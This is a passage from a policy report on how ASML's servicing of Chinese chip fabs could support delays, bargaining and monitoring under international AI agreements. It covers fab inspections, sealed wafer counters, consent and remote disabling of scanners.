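ASML was therefore willing to use what it learns from its machines to answer an accusation. But the information covered only where EUV machines were, not what Chinese customers were making on DUV scanners. It also didn't settle the dispute, because a government can be reassured by a toolmaker's records only if it trusts the toolmaker. Senior American officials continued to say anonymously that ASML was not acting in good faith, though they gave no public evidence.

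According to 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, the Dutch book *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The Most Important Machine in the World") alleges that ASML's chief executive proposed an alternative to a servicing ban. The company would keep serving Chinese customers, and its engineers would report on developments inside those customers' fabs. The book quotes a senior US official as saying that ASML could be Washington's "eyes and ears in China".

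ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) calls any reference to such an offer factually incorrect and significantly misleading. The allegation is weak evidence that ASML made the offer, and an offer would not show that its engineers ever reported anything. DIGITIMES's *ASML hit by explosive spy allegations, testing limits of semiconductor neutrality* describes unprecedented scrutiny of the company after the book came out. Even if the allegation is false, a Chinese fab that believed it would have good reason to restrict what ASML's engineers could see.

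### Proposals for inspecting fabs

Fab inspections would be a more open way to get this information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes them among ten ways to detect violations. Inspectors could count a fab's lithography machines or measure its floor space to estimate the most chips it could make. They could also examine sample chips, perhaps halfway through production, to check that they followed agreed designs. Inspectors could visit from time to time or stay permanently, as they did at some missile facilities under the START I arms treaty.

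Other proposals add detail:

- *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical system in which toolmakers and advanced fabs account for every cutting-edge chipmaking machine. Inspectors search for undeclared machines, watch what enters and leaves, and place instruments on the production line.
- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds cameras, interviews with employees and checks of inventory.
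- *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests capping the number of chips a fab may make. It also suggests shutting some fabs down, which other countries could confirm from satellite images and electricity use.

Counting scanners would not be enough to enforce a cap near China's current output, because the scanners could make far more. Even on the previous section's pessimistic assumptions about yield and passes per wafer, the 270 ASML scanners thought capable of 7-nanometre work could make about 81 million dies a year for chips like the Ascend 950. That is 27 times the roughly three million needed for Huawei's expected output in 2026.

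A count of scanners would be more useful for finding a secret fab, because any missing from the declared sites would have to be somewhere else. Service records could help, since a hidden scanner would still need parts and repairs. But immersion scanners are much more common in China than EUV machines are anywhere, and independent engineers have already replaced major parts in some of them. An agreement that relied on service records would therefore have to cover contractors, used-parts dealers and Chinese parts makers as well as ASML.

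To enforce a cap on AI chips, inspectors would need to follow wafers through the production line or count finished dies before they left the fab. Inspectors could do this without ASML, but ASML's engineers could install and check the monitoring instruments, and could tell inspectors whether an unusual reading came from a fault or from tampering.

### Secrecy and consent

Using field service engineers as inspectors might save money, but it could make both jobs harder. An engineer enters a fab because the owner wants a machine repaired, while an inspector enters because a government has agreed to let someone check on it. If one person did both, a fab's owner might delay a repair to keep the inspector out, and the engineer would have to choose between keeping the customer's confidence and fulfilling a duty to report. ASML also serves competing chipmakers, so if it passed on SMIC's production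 data, TSMC and Samsung might wonder whether it would share theirs too.

Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors limited access, enough to detect a violation but not to see everything a facility does. In a fab, this could mean a sealed counter that records the number of wafers exposed but not the patterns or process settings. Inspectors could check the seal for damage, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with seals on nuclear material. The counter would protect most commercial secrets but still reveal how much the fab produces, which SMIC may want to hide from competitors and the US government.

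China would have to agree to any of this. Wasil and colleagues note that inspections require permission from the country under suspicion, and that governments may see them as a threat to privacy and sovereignty. China would probably want similar access in return, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let both the United States and China check compliance. Washington would then have to decide whether to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres and fabs. Someone who mainly wanted a national lead would probably refuse, but a safety agreement may be impossible without such an exchange.

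Monitoring built into the chips themselves would be less intrusive than fab inspections, but it would take longer to put in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that devices to measure how much computation a chip performs would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If servicing leverage declines by 20% a year, 17% to 29% of today's leverage would be left by then. Governments that want to trade servicing for checks on AI chips would therefore do better to ask for fab inspections first.

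### Remote disabling

ASML assured Dutch officials that it could take the more drastic step of remotely disabling its machines if China invaded Taiwan, according to NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024). American officials had privately raised concerns about what would happen after an invasion. The trade publication Evertiq, citing Bloomberg, says that the claim concerned EUV machines and that these would stop working anyway without their technicians.

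China has no EUV machines from ASML, and these reports do not show that the company can switch off immersion scanners in Chinese fabs. Refusing to renew software keys could disable some of their functions. For safety purposes, the threat of a shutdown could easily backfire, because a fab that feared a remote shutdown would disconnect its scanners from ASML's network, and ASML would lose the data that make servicing useful for monitoring.

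### Where the three uses conflict

A full cut-off would cause the most delay, but foreign governments would lose most of their bargaining power and their source of information about Chinese fabs. ASML's engineers would no longer be in the fabs, and independent contractors would have no reason to tell foreign governments what they saw. China would also have no service left to protect. Governments could still offer to send ASML's engineers back, but the offer would lose value as scanners failed beyond repair and Chinese engineers learned to manage without ASML.

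Bargaining and monitoring can also conflict. To make a threat believable, a government has to show that it is ready to withdraw the engineers. That would give fabs more reason to train their own staff and rely less on the engineers, whose presence gives ASML its information. A long-term agreement with clear conditions would reduce this problem, because fabs could expect service to continue if they complied.

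A selective ban could combine all three uses only if governments knew which lines make AI chips. They would stop servicing those lines and continue servicing the others, which would cause some delay while keeping engineers in most fabs. But SMIC could move the AI work to another building after the engineers left the first one. To track such moves, officials would need the kind of information that engineers and inspectors can get only if China lets them in.
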